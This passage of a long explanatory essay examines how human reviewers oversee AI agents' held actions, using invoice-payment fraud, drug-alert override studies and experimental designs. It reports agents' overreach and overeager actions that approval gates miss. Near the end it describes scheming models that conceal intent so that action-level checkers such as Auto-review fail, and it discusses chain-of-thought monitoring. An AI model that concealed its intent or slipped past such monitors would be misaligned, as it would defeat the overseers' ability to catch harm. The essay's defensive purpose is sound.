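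Attempts to help people find rare targets have had little success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. When targets are rare, feedback after every image can worsen the problem because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave this feedback.

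*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, instead attributes missed rare targets mainly to drifting attention. Breaks and shorter sessions should help if reviewers' attention drifts, but not if reviewers require more evidence because harm is rare, since a rested reviewer will still require just as much.

### Overridden drug warnings

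Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for years. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that can be dangerous together, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates from earlier studies that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings, with rates ranging from 55.4% to 95.7% between studies. The review is a preprint that hasn't yet passed peer review.

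Clinicians can be right to override a warning, for example if it is a duplicate or they already monitor the patient for the side effect. People often attribute overrides to alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant warnings lead clinicians to dismiss useful ones. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues cover, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

Researchers also rarely measure the fatigue itself. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level. A payment team could do the same by tracking how often each reviewer stops payments that later prove fraudulent, a figure that could fall to zero while the approval rate stayed at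 97%.

The content of a warning can greatly affect how often clinicians override it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes software that warned about a common group of painkillers only for patients whose genes made them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%). The published counts imply that they overrode 60% when the patient had been prescribed such a drug before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. Clinicians seem to have distinguished between the cases, perhaps because they knew that the patient had tolerated the drug before, although a previous prescription doesn't prove that the next one is safe.

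### Whether a reason changes the override rate

More information in a warning doesn't necessarily change what doctors do. *Adherence to drug–drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients* (Duke, Li and Dexter, 2012) reports a six-month randomised trial, with 1,029 doctors, of warnings about drug combinations that can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels. One group's warnings resembled the invoice notice in that they included the patient's latest potassium and kidney results, so a doctor could see why this patient was at risk. The other group saw the usual warnings.

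Horn and Hansten report in *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* that the extra laboratory results didn't reduce patients' exposure to the dangerous drug combinations. They conclude that information alone is probably not enough to change doctors' behaviour. This is the closest evidence against the idea that a better reason will overcome habit. However, a laboratory value differs from a missing call-back because it shows a raised risk without giving the doctor one quick check that would settle the matter.

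Requiring the person to give a reason has also had disappointing results. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors chose no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which only repeats that a doctor overrode the warning. Of the 13,461 reasons doctors typed themselves, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

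These figures don't show whether the request for a reason made anyone reconsider. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that hospitals have tried requiring reasons for serious warnings, but that the evidence comes from single sites. A payment screen that asks for a reason should at least reject empty answers, and someone should read a sample of the rest.

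How hard the software makes it to override a flag seems to matter more. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, one hospital's strictest level stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged, the middle level 54.2% and simple reminders 1.0%. The levels covered different problems, so the comparison isn't a fair test of strictness, but it shows how little a reminder may achieve.

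Hospitals can also show fewer warnings. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and Dongelmans, 2024) reports a randomised trial in nine intensive care units that limited warnings to high-risk drug combinations. Staff gave patients 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This is better evidence than a lower override rate, because it measures what patients received.

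### How long one hold takes

The number of holds also limits what a reviewer can do about each one. If *r* reviewers each have *h* minutes a day for *N* held actions, the time per action is

$$t = \frac{r \times h}{N}$$

Suppose one reviewer in the accounts department has six hours a day to review held payments. Reading a notice takes one minute, and phoning a supplier takes another six.

| Held payments per day | Time for each | What the reviewer can do |
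|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 min 12 s | Read each notice and phone every supplier |
| 120 | 3 min | Read each notice and phone about one supplier in three |
| 480 | 45 s | Skim each notice |

At 480 payments a day, even the best notice fails because the reviewer has no time to make the call it recommends. Reading and phoning about every payment, at seven minutes each, would take 56 hours a day, which is more than nine reviewers' time.

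Approval prompts for everyday tasks take much less time. In Yan's experiment, participants asked to approve every action spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. Those who saw only the ten prompts selected by a model spent 12.0 seconds on each but didn't block more overreach, so showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them check more carefully.

Reviewing all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot at 7.9 seconds each would take about 95 minutes. Reviewing only the three that reached a user, at five minutes each, would take 15 minutes. These times leave out the disruption to someone's other work, so they understate the burden of frequent prompts.

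### Fewer holds and grouped approvals

A company can start by moving the routine holds that reviewers almost never refuse into a separate queue. Suppose that 17% of the holds with a failing claim are harmful, as in the earlier example, and that 50 such holds share a queue with 450 routine holds, of which 0.1% are harmful. About nine of the 500 actions, or 1.8%, are then harmful. If the low-prevalence effect applies, the reviewer will become less suspicious of every case, including the 50 that deserve suspicion. Separate queues avoid this, and the company can release some of the routine holds automatically if it keeps checking a random sample.

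Firm rules can also replace questions to reviewers. A rule such as "never pay an account that nobody has confirmed" blocks the payment before it reaches a reviewer, whereas "ask about new accounts" leaves the decision to whoever is on duty, who may be tired. Yan suggests another way to reduce prompts: the system can detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. For payments, such a rule should depend on confirmed records, since a tired reviewer's past approvals are poor evidence that an account is safe.

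Grouping actions into a plan turns many small decisions into one larger one. For example, the agent could present the week's 50 invoices as a single payment run. Suppose 47 of the payments go to accounts that haven't changed and three go to new accounts. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on the 47 as a group and seven minutes on each of the other three, the review takes 31 minutes. Spending seven minutes on every invoice would take 350.

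The three exceptions should appear outside the list, because a reviewer could easily miss them among 47 ordinary payments. The approval should cover only the amounts and accounts in the plan, and the gate still has to check that each payment matches them before it runs.

### Rotating reviewers and limiting the queue

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that giving reviewers breaks or passing the queue to someone else could help, but the benefit may be limited. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, dangerous commands are equally likely in either half, and a reviewer catches 17% of them in the first half and 5% in the second. One reviewer then catches 11% on average. Two fresh reviewers with 50 prompts each would catch 17% and still miss five in six, if the fall comes from fatigue and not from differences between testers. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new reviewer may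 not know that a colleague phoned the supplier yesterday.

A limit on the queue follows from the time per hold. A reviewer with six hours who needs seven minutes for each payment can handle at most 51 a day, but the company should plan for fewer. In a simple queueing model, where payments arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from hold to decision is

$$W = \frac{t}{1 - \rho}$$

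*t* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. With 41 payments a day, *ρ* is about 0.8, and waiting and review together take an average of 35 minutes per payment. With 49 a day, that average rises to about two and a half hours. Above 51 a day, the backlog keeps growing, and the reviewer can keep up only by spending less time on each payment.

The company also has to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. Releasing the oldest payments automatically would let a criminal get a payment through by flooding the gate with harmless ones. It is safer to leave the extra payments on hold and call in another reviewer. If the queue fills often, the company needs more staff or a gate that holds fewer harmless payments.

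## Testing whether an explanation helps reviewers

To find out whether "no call-back record" works better than "risk 0.82", a company has to give the two messages to different reviewers and compare their decisions. Comparing decisions from before and after a new notice isn't enough, because the staff, the payments and the amount of fraud can also change.

### Four screens for the same payments

A basic test divides reviewers at random into four groups:

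| Group | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Data only | The held payment and its details |
| Score | The same, with "Risk: 0.82" |
| Claim | The same as the first group, with "Account ownership not confirmed: no call-back record" |
| Claim and source | The same as the claim group, with a link to the supplier's entries in the call log |

The score and claim groups compare the two invoice messages directly. The last two groups show whether the link adds anything.

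The company should assign reviewers, not individual payments, to the groups. A reviewer who has read "no call-back record" ten times may start opening the call log for every payment, including those that show only a score.

All four groups need access to the same facts, as the log and ledger groups had in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Every reviewer should be able to open the call log through the ordinary menus, and the link should only make opening it quicker.

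A fifth group could see an empty reason, such as "This payment requires review". Without this group, the company can't tell whether reviewers respond to the reason's content or just to being given a reason. The fraud analysts at the online retailer did about as well with random features as with real explanations.

### Cases where the notice is wrong

If the checker's reason is always right, a reviewer who believes everything on the screen looks the same as one who checks it. The test therefore needs four types of payment:

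| | The stated reason is right | The stated reason is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful payment | Nobody called, and a criminal owns the account | A call is on file, but the purchase order is forged |
| Harmless payment | Nobody called, but the supplier really did change banks | A call is on file, and the gate overlooked it |

In all four cases, the claim group's notice reads "no call-back record". A reviewer who checks only that claim will find that a record does exist in both cases on the right. They will then correctly approve the harmless payment, but may also approve the one with the forged order. The score group needs matching errors, such as a low score on a fraudulent payment.

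Test designers could easily leave out harmless payments with no call on file. If they do, and the notices are accurate, a reviewer can get a perfect score by refusing every payment whose notice names a failing claim.

The company should analyse cases where the reason was right separately from cases where it was wrong, because an average can hide over-reliance. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of AI advice and by 3.8 points with another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no clear difference, so the overall gain doesn't show that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice.

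Professionals need this test too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

### What to record

Four measures cover most of what the company needs to know:

- **Harmful actions released**, as a share of all harmful actions in the test.
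- **Harmless actions refused**, as a share of all harmless ones.
- **Time** from opening the case to the final decision, including any phone call.
- **Source opened**, meaning that the reviewer opened the call log or another original record before deciding.

The fourth measure helps explain the first two. If the claim group releases less fraud and also opens the call log more often, the notice probably worked by prompting the check. If the group releases less fraud without opening anything, its members may just have become more suspicious. Opening a record doesn't prove that someone read it, so this measure can't replace the others.

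Reviewers also need a way to make the phone call during a test. A colleague can answer a special number and follow a script for each supplier. The company should count the decision each reviewer makes after the call, and separately list payments still on hold at the deadline. Otherwise, a group could seem to release little fraud only because it decided few cases.

### Better judgement or just more refusals

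The first two measures belong together because a notice can reduce one mistake by increasing the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people find rare targets, also applies here. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to analyse how people detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. For held actions, sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful actions refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless actions refused})$$

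On the *z* scale, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a reviewer refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often, *d*′ is 0, whether the reviewer refuses 5% or 95% of each.

The participants in Yan's simulated day who approved or denied every action refused 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions. This gives

$$d' = z(0.596) - z(0.059) \approx 0.24 - (-1.56) \approx 1.8$$

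Suppose that two new notices both raise the first share to 75%:

| | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Notice A | 75% | 12.9% | 1.8 |
| Notice B | 75% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

Notice A makes people refuse more actions, both harmful and harmless, without making them better at telling the two apart. People shown notice B catch as much harm as those shown notice A without refusing more harmless actions, so their judgement has improved.

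Notice A could still save money. If 17 of 100 held payments are fraudulent and each payment is worth 18,400 euros, reviewers who see the notice stop two or three more frauds, worth about 48,000 euros, and refuse about six more honest payments, which costs about 1,200 euros. But the company could probably get the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter, which doesn't require an explanation, so it should report the cost of the mistakes alongside *d*′.

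This measure also helps to interpret Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens, in which people shown more evidence refused more actions of both kinds. The published counts give a *d*′ of about 1.26 for the short description, 1.45 for the exact details, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for the ledger. This rise suggests that the extra evidence improved people's judgement as well as making them more cautious. The 0.17 difference between the log and the ledger could easily be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 0.27 even if all the decisions were independent.

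Two values of *d*′ are comparable only if they come from the same cases or equally difficult ones. A team can raise its *d*′ just by testing with fraud that is easier to spot. A catch rate alone, such as the 13.6% in Anthropic's study of testers, isn't enough to calculate *d*′ because it leaves out the harmless actions people refused.

### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions with the present screen, and the company wants to detect an improvement to 25%. Each reviewer gets one planted case, a test action with a known right answer, among ordinary ones. The company accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size (the power). The number of reviewers per group is approximately

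$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ is 0.136 and *p*₂ is 0.25. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. The result is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.1175 + 0.1875)}{0.114^2} \approx 184.2$$

The company therefore needs about 185 reviewers per group, or 740 for all four. If it compares three notices with the original screen and divides the 5% risk among the comparisons, it needs about 246 per group.

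The size of the improvement matters most:

| Catch rate with the new notice | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|
| 18% | 1,075 |
| 25% | 185 |
| 40% | 41 |

Detecting a small difference therefore takes many reviewers. If naming the claim raised the rate to 25% and adding the link raised it to 30%, the company would need about 1,250 reviewers in each of the last two groups to confirm the link's effect. A smaller company might test only the score against the full notice with its link, since that difference is likely to be the largest.

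Hiring strangers online would make these numbers easier to reach, but their results could be a poor guide to how clerks would do, because someone who has never worked in accounts may not know why the phone number in the email is unsafe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used novices.

The company should also write down its main measure, group size and rules for excluding data before the test starts. Yan did this publicly before collecting the main data. Hossain and colleagues didn't, so they describe their analysis as exploratory.

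### When each reviewer sees several cases

Showing each reviewer several planted cases reduces the number of reviewers, but by less than one might expect. A careful reviewer tends to catch many cases and a careless one to miss many, so eight decisions by one person contain less information than one decision each by eight people. If each reviewer sees *m* harmful cases and the correlation between one person's decisions is *ρ*, the number of decisions needed grows by the factor

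$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If each reviewer decides eight cases and the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer is 0.2, the number of decisions needed per group rises by a factor of 2.4, from 185 to 444. That takes 56 reviewers per group. The company would need only 24 per group if each reviewer's decisions were unrelated to one another, and 185 if each reviewer always caught everything or nothing.

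The analysis has to account for the same people and scenarios appearing in many decisions. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios, because treating their 960 decisions as independent would have overstated the precision of their results. A test also needs varied scenarios, because if all the planted cases are versions of one fraudulent email, it shows only how reviewers handle that email, however many people take part.

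A reviewer who notices the first planted fraud may look harder for the next one, so results from later cases may overstate how closely reviewers normally look. The company can check for this by comparing results on the first planted case with those on later ones. It should also keep the share of harmful cases close to that in the real queue, because people miss a larger share of harmful cases when such cases are rare.

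With only eight harmful cases, some reviewers will refuse all of them or none, and *z* has no finite value at 0% or 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number refused and 1 to the total, so 8 of 8 becomes 8.5 of 9, or 94%.

### Why trust ratings and guessing games mislead

It is much easier to ask reviewers whether they trust a notice, or to have them guess what the checker will decide, than to measure whether the notice helps them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both of the easier methods in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of ingredients it had recognised.

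In the first experiment, 183 people guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, 65 people judged the meals themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation in front of them:

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's decision: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Guessing the AI's decision: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Judging the meal: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
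| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy did not differ between the two explanations in the guessing task, but it differed by 15 percentage points when people made real decisions with wrong advice. People who judged the meals trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists, although the lists made them more likely to follow its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

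Guessing the AI's answer may force people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. In a third study, 11 people explained their reasoning as they judged meals, and their preferences resembled those from the guessing task. A company can ask a clerk to think aloud to find out whether they understand "call-back", but it shouldn't measure catch rates in the same session.

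Trust ratings are partly related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also followed its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People tended to report higher reliance if they used the explanations more, and lower reliance if they used the underlying evidence more. A notice that gets reviewers to open the call log might therefore receive lower trust ratings than one that persuades them without a check.

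### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined measured this only from the final decision, which doesn't show whether the notice convinced the reviewer or the reviewer would have made the same decision anyway.

Another ten studies used a method from 2023 that also records what the person decided before seeing the advice. It considers only cases where the person and the advice disagree at first, and calculates two shares:

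$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first decisions that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first decisions kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first decisions that met wrong advice}}$$

Suppose reviewers decide on a set of payments without a notice, then see the notice and can change their decisions. On 40 payments, the reviewers were wrong and the notice was right, and they change their decision on 24, so relative AI reliance is 60%. On 30 others, the reviewers were right and the notice was wrong, and they keep their decision on 21, so relative self-reliance is 70%. The company needs to measure both because a more persuasive notice could raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

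Making reviewers decide before they see the notice can itself reduce over-reliance, as the experiments on cognitive forcing found, so this method's results may not apply to a payment gate where reviewers see the notice immediately. The method works best in a separate test with past payments. For the live queue, the shares of harmful and harmless actions refused are a simpler measure.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two losses that both methods can mix. One comes from following the advice too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell when to follow it. The framework measures both against how well a rational person would do on the same task.

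A simplified example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a notice gives the right advice on 80 of 100 payments, and three reviewers use it differently:

| Reviewer | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| Carla | 50 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 70 |

Ben follows the advice as often as Ana does, but he can't tell when it is wrong. Links to the original records might help him. Carla recognises every wrong notice but also rejects 30 right ones, so she may need evidence of how accurate the notices have been.

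### Planted cases in a live queue

A separate test can't show how reviewers behave during routine work months later. To measure that, the company can add test cases to the real queue. These should be invented payments with known answers, because letting a real fraud through to test a reviewer could lose money.

The number of planted frauds needed depends on how precisely the reviewers' catch rate has to be measured. If the true rate is about 60%, 92 planted frauds give an estimate within about 10 percentage points. Five reviewers who each handle 50 held payments a day would review that many in 37 working days if one payment in 100 is a planted fraud. At seven minutes each, the planted frauds would take the team about 18 minutes a day.

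Comparing two notices takes longer. To detect a rise from 60% to 75%, the company needs about 150 planted frauds for each notice, which takes this team 120 working days even if each reviewer's decisions are independent of one another. The same team can switch between the notices from month to month, in a random order, though reviewers will carry over some habits from one to the other. The results are too uncertain to judge individual reviewers, because after 37 days each has seen only about 18 planted frauds and the margin of error is about 23 points either way.

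Planting one harmful payment in every 100 adds little to a queue where 17% of payments are already harmful. In a queue of routine holds where 0.1% are harmful, it makes harmful payments about 11 times as common. Reviewers may then pay more attention, which is useful, but the measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

To keep the cases safe, the company should separate them from anything that can move money:

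- The planted payment exists only on the review screen, so "Approve" sends nothing to the bank. Anthropic's study worked in a similar way by changing only the text of a permission prompt.
- The supplier is invented, and its phone number reaches a colleague who knows about the test. A real supplier could otherwise receive a worrying call about its bank account.
- The system reveals the case right after the decision, before the reviewer reports a fraud or warns other staff.
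- A hidden label keeps the case out of fraud statistics, blocked-account lists and the data used to train the checker.
- Planting stops when the queue is full, so that no real supplier waits because of a test.

Reviewers should know beforehand that the queue contains test cases, roughly how many there are, what the system records and who sees the results, but not which cases are tests. Secret testing could damage their trust once someone finds out, and a reviewer who suspects it may treat a real fraud as another test. Reviewers should therefore be told to handle every payment as real.

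The company should use the results to improve the notice, the workload and the training. If reviewers lose a bonus for each planted fraud they miss, they have a reason to refuse every doubtful payment, and honest suppliers will wait longer to be paid. For the same reason, the team should report how many harmless payments reviewers refused alongside how many frauds they caught.

### Warning signs in routine logs

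Planted cases take weeks to give an answer, but the ordinary logs can show earlier that reviewers may have stopped using the notice.

Very fast approvals are one sign of carelessness. The first four parts of the invoice notice contain about 80 words, which take 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Experienced reviewers can skip familiar wording, so a 12-second approval doesn't prove carelessness. But a reviewer who approves in three seconds, with a new supplier and a new account on the screen, is probably being careless. A recorded call that lasted less time than it takes to dial the number also needs an explanation.

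Review time has to be measured from when the reviewer opens the case. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved more over time, yet the median delay between the agent's submission and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The longer delay could reflect a growing backlog, so it doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully.

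Rising approval rates are also ambiguous, because the agents' work may have improved. To check this, the study calculated the change separately for each agent, using 108 reviewers who had dealt with at least two agents. If one agent's work had improved, its approval rate should have changed much more than the others'. A payment team can make the same comparison between types of payment.

An approval rate that doesn't vary with the stated reason is more informative. Suppose two reviewers each decide 500 held payments:

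| Reason for the hold | Payments | First reviewer approves | Second reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, all checks passed | 400 | 396 (99%) | 380 (95%) |
| No call-back record | 80 | 66 (82.5%) | 76 (95%) |
| Bank reports only a close match | 20 | 13 (65%) | 19 (95%) |
| Total | 500 | 475 (95%) | 475 (95%) |

Their overall rates are the same, but only the first reviewer's decisions depend on the notice. The second may be approving 19 payments in 20 whatever the screen shows. Before drawing that conclusion, the company should check that both reviewers received similar payments and that the sample is large enough, since 20 close matches is a small number.

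Other signs include approvals despite a failing claim when nobody opened the source or recorded a call, the same typed reason on every exception, and long runs of approvals at the end of a shift. Any of these could have an innocent cause. For example, a reviewer may have phoned the supplier from a mobile and forgotten to record it. The company should go over a sample of these decisions with the reviewer and then plant more cases held for the same reason.

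## What explanations cannot do as oversight

A company can lose money even if its notices do well on all of these tests, because the gate produces no notice for the harmful actions it misses. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, missed 17% of real overeager actions.

A company can reply to this by checking a sample of the actions that the gate allowed. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the gate released about 99,517, of which 17 were harmful. If someone checks 1,000 of these at random, the chance of finding at least one harmful action is

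$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{17}{99{,}517}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.16$$

Finding no harmful actions in a sample isn't very reassuring. If reviewers check 1,000 actions and find none harmful, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 300 in every 100,000 actions.

The company will find more harmful payments if it samples where it expects them. Suppose 2,000 of the released payments went to accounts that had changed in the past month, and 10 of the 17 harmful ones were among them. Checking 1,000 of those 2,000 should find about five. Some of the sample must still come from the other payments, since the gate may have missed a fraud because nobody thought that kind of payment was risky. Complaints can also reveal missed frauds, since a supplier whose money went to a criminal will eventually ask why the company hasn't paid.

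### When facts change or rules no longer fit

A record that is correct when the gate checks it can be wrong by the time the payment is made. In *After ‘Allow:’ What Must Still Be True Before AI Acts?*, Muro describes a gate that allows a $42,000 payment. Three minutes later, while the payment is still in the queue, the company puts the supplier under fraud review. An accurate explanation of the gate's decision would not have stopped the payment. The gate has to repeat its checks just before execution, as with an approved hold.

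Rules also go out of date. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) argues that a company should reauthorise an agent whenever the underlying model, the workflow or an outside service changes, rather than rely only on periodic validation. A rule written for an agent that could only draft payments may be much too loose once the agent can send them.

Relying on a true claim can also be a mistake. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) describes cases in which text is relevant and factually correct but does not authorize the action. It may be true that the supplier is waiting for its 18,400 euros and has threatened to stop deliveries, but neither fact authorizes a payment to the new account.

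### Harmless steps with a harmful result

A gate that checks actions one at a time can allow every step of a harmful sequence. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, for example, an attachment looked harmless to people until they learned where its contents came from.

The problem is harder if the model is scheming, meaning that it strategically conceals its intent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against this. The model's request may look harmless, or the model may act inside the sandbox, where the checker doesn't see it. A better-written reason can't fix this, because the checker can give reasons only for what it receives.

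OpenAI therefore recommends additional monitoring, including of the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes automated monitors that follow an agent as it acts and either stop it or alert a person. Looking at a whole run also gives a checker more chances to catch a problem. In one of OpenAI's harder tests, Auto-review would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs. But if a checker rejects only the last step, the earlier steps have already taken effect.

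A simpler safeguard for payments is a cap on the total. If the agent can send at most 30,000 euros a month to recently changed accounts, the company can lose no more than that each month through these payments, even if the gate approves every one.

### Reviewers who understand but cannot refuse

A clerk who understands "no call-back record" may still have only 45 seconds to review each payment. Oversight is also a skill, according to Singapore Law Watch: a doctor needs enough medical judgement to recognise a recommendation that makes no sense, and a civil servant has to know when a case is unusual enough to escalate. Reviewers may lose this skill if the software does all the checking. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites airlines, which train pilots on how automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand now and then. Payment reviewers could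 likewise check a few invoices each week without seeing the gate's findings.

Clerks also need the authority to refuse a payment, which is harder to give them through training. If the finance director wants the money sent by noon and can overrule the clerk with one click, the clerk's understanding of the notice makes no difference. The company can require a call-back that the director can't waive alone. It can also plant a test case in which a senior colleague presses for an exception, to find out whether clerks feel able to refuse.

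### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021) makes a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Canada, for instance, requires people to make the final decisions when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, which is also what a reviewer provides at a gate.

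He argues that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the vast majority of the research he reviews suggests they can't do so reliably. He also argues that the policies make things worse. They let an agency use an algorithm as long as someone oversees it, and the agency can meet that condition by appointing a person, whether or not that person catches anything. The agency then has less reason to fix the algorithm or to ask whether it should use one for the decision at all, and it can blame front-line staff for the errors.

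The same thing can happen to a company that pays invoices. Suppose it lets its agent pay up to 2,000 euros without a reviewer, and then raises the limit to 25,000 because a person will now review each payment. A criminal who always asks for the full limit used to get 2,000 euros. If the reviewer stops half of the frauds, the average loss per attempt is now 12,500 euros. With *L*₀ as the old limit, *L*₁ as the new one and *h* as the share of frauds the reviewer stops, the change reduces the loss per attempt only if

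$$h > 1 - \frac{L_0}{L_1} = 1 - \frac{2{,}000}{25{,}000} = 0.92$$

The reviewer would have to stop more than 92% of the frauds, far more than the fraud analysts at the online retailer managed.

Green's objection has two reasonable answers. First, many of his examples concern predictions that nobody can check at the time, whereas the invoice reviewer can phone the supplier. Second, if the company would run the same gate with the same limit without a reviewer, even a weak reviewer prevents some losses. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the company adds the reviewer to its other safeguards or uses the reviewer as an excuse to loosen them.

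Green still sees a place for both algorithms and oversight in government, and proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. It can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved that justification. A company has no public vote, but before raising the agent's limit it could require results from planted cases and have someone outside the project judge them.

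### Who takes the blame

In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in a complex automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, she argues, the person may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system as a whole fails, whether or not anyone intended this.

A clear notice can make it more likely that the clerk is blamed for a fraud. The log records that the clerk saw "NOT CONFIRMED" and pressed "Approve without a call", but not that the clerk had 480 payments to decide that day or that the supplier didn't answer two calls. If the notice had been vague, investigators would at least have had to ask what the clerk could have known.

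The company can reduce this unfairness by logging, with each decision, the length of the queue, the time available and any pressure from managers. Sometimes the blame will be fair, as with a clerk who had ten payments to review and a working phone but chose not to use it. But the people who set the workload and the agent's limit share the responsibility. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, said in November that users can delegate execution to an agent but not ownership of the outcome.

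### Appeals, audits and repairs

Someone who accepts all of these objections can still want the gate to state a reason, because the reason may later help someone other than the reviewer.

One use of an explanation is to help people appeal. A supplier who learns that the bank reported only a close match can send proof of its trading name, but it can't act on "risk 0.82". Green himself lists the lack of notice, and of a real chance to inspect and challenge a decision, among the problems of automated government decisions.

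Auditors need explanations, but they also need much more information. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* says static logs of prompts are insufficient and recommends that institutions keep the exact content of each tool call, the messages between systems, the thresholds in force and, where the model runs locally, the model itself. Even with these records, an audit across several companies is limited by the weakest unrecorded handover between them. If an outside provider won't release what the auditor needs, the paper recommends delegating less or running the model locally. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that outsiders can't inspect the limits a gate enforces unless the company also declares them in a form they can examine.

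The best argument for giving reasons may be that they help to repair bad rules. Suppose the gate holds 300 payments a month because of a close match, and reviewers approve 294 of them after finding that the supplier trades under another name. The company can add confirmed trading names to the supplier file and avoid 294 reviews a month, or about 34 hours of work at seven minutes each. Reviewers would be no better at deciding, but far fewer honest suppliers would have to wait. Scores alone would have hidden the pattern. An unfaithful rationale from a model could be worse than a score, because the company would repair the wrong rule.

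Repairs of this kind mostly correct false holds. For missed actions, the company still has to sample.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

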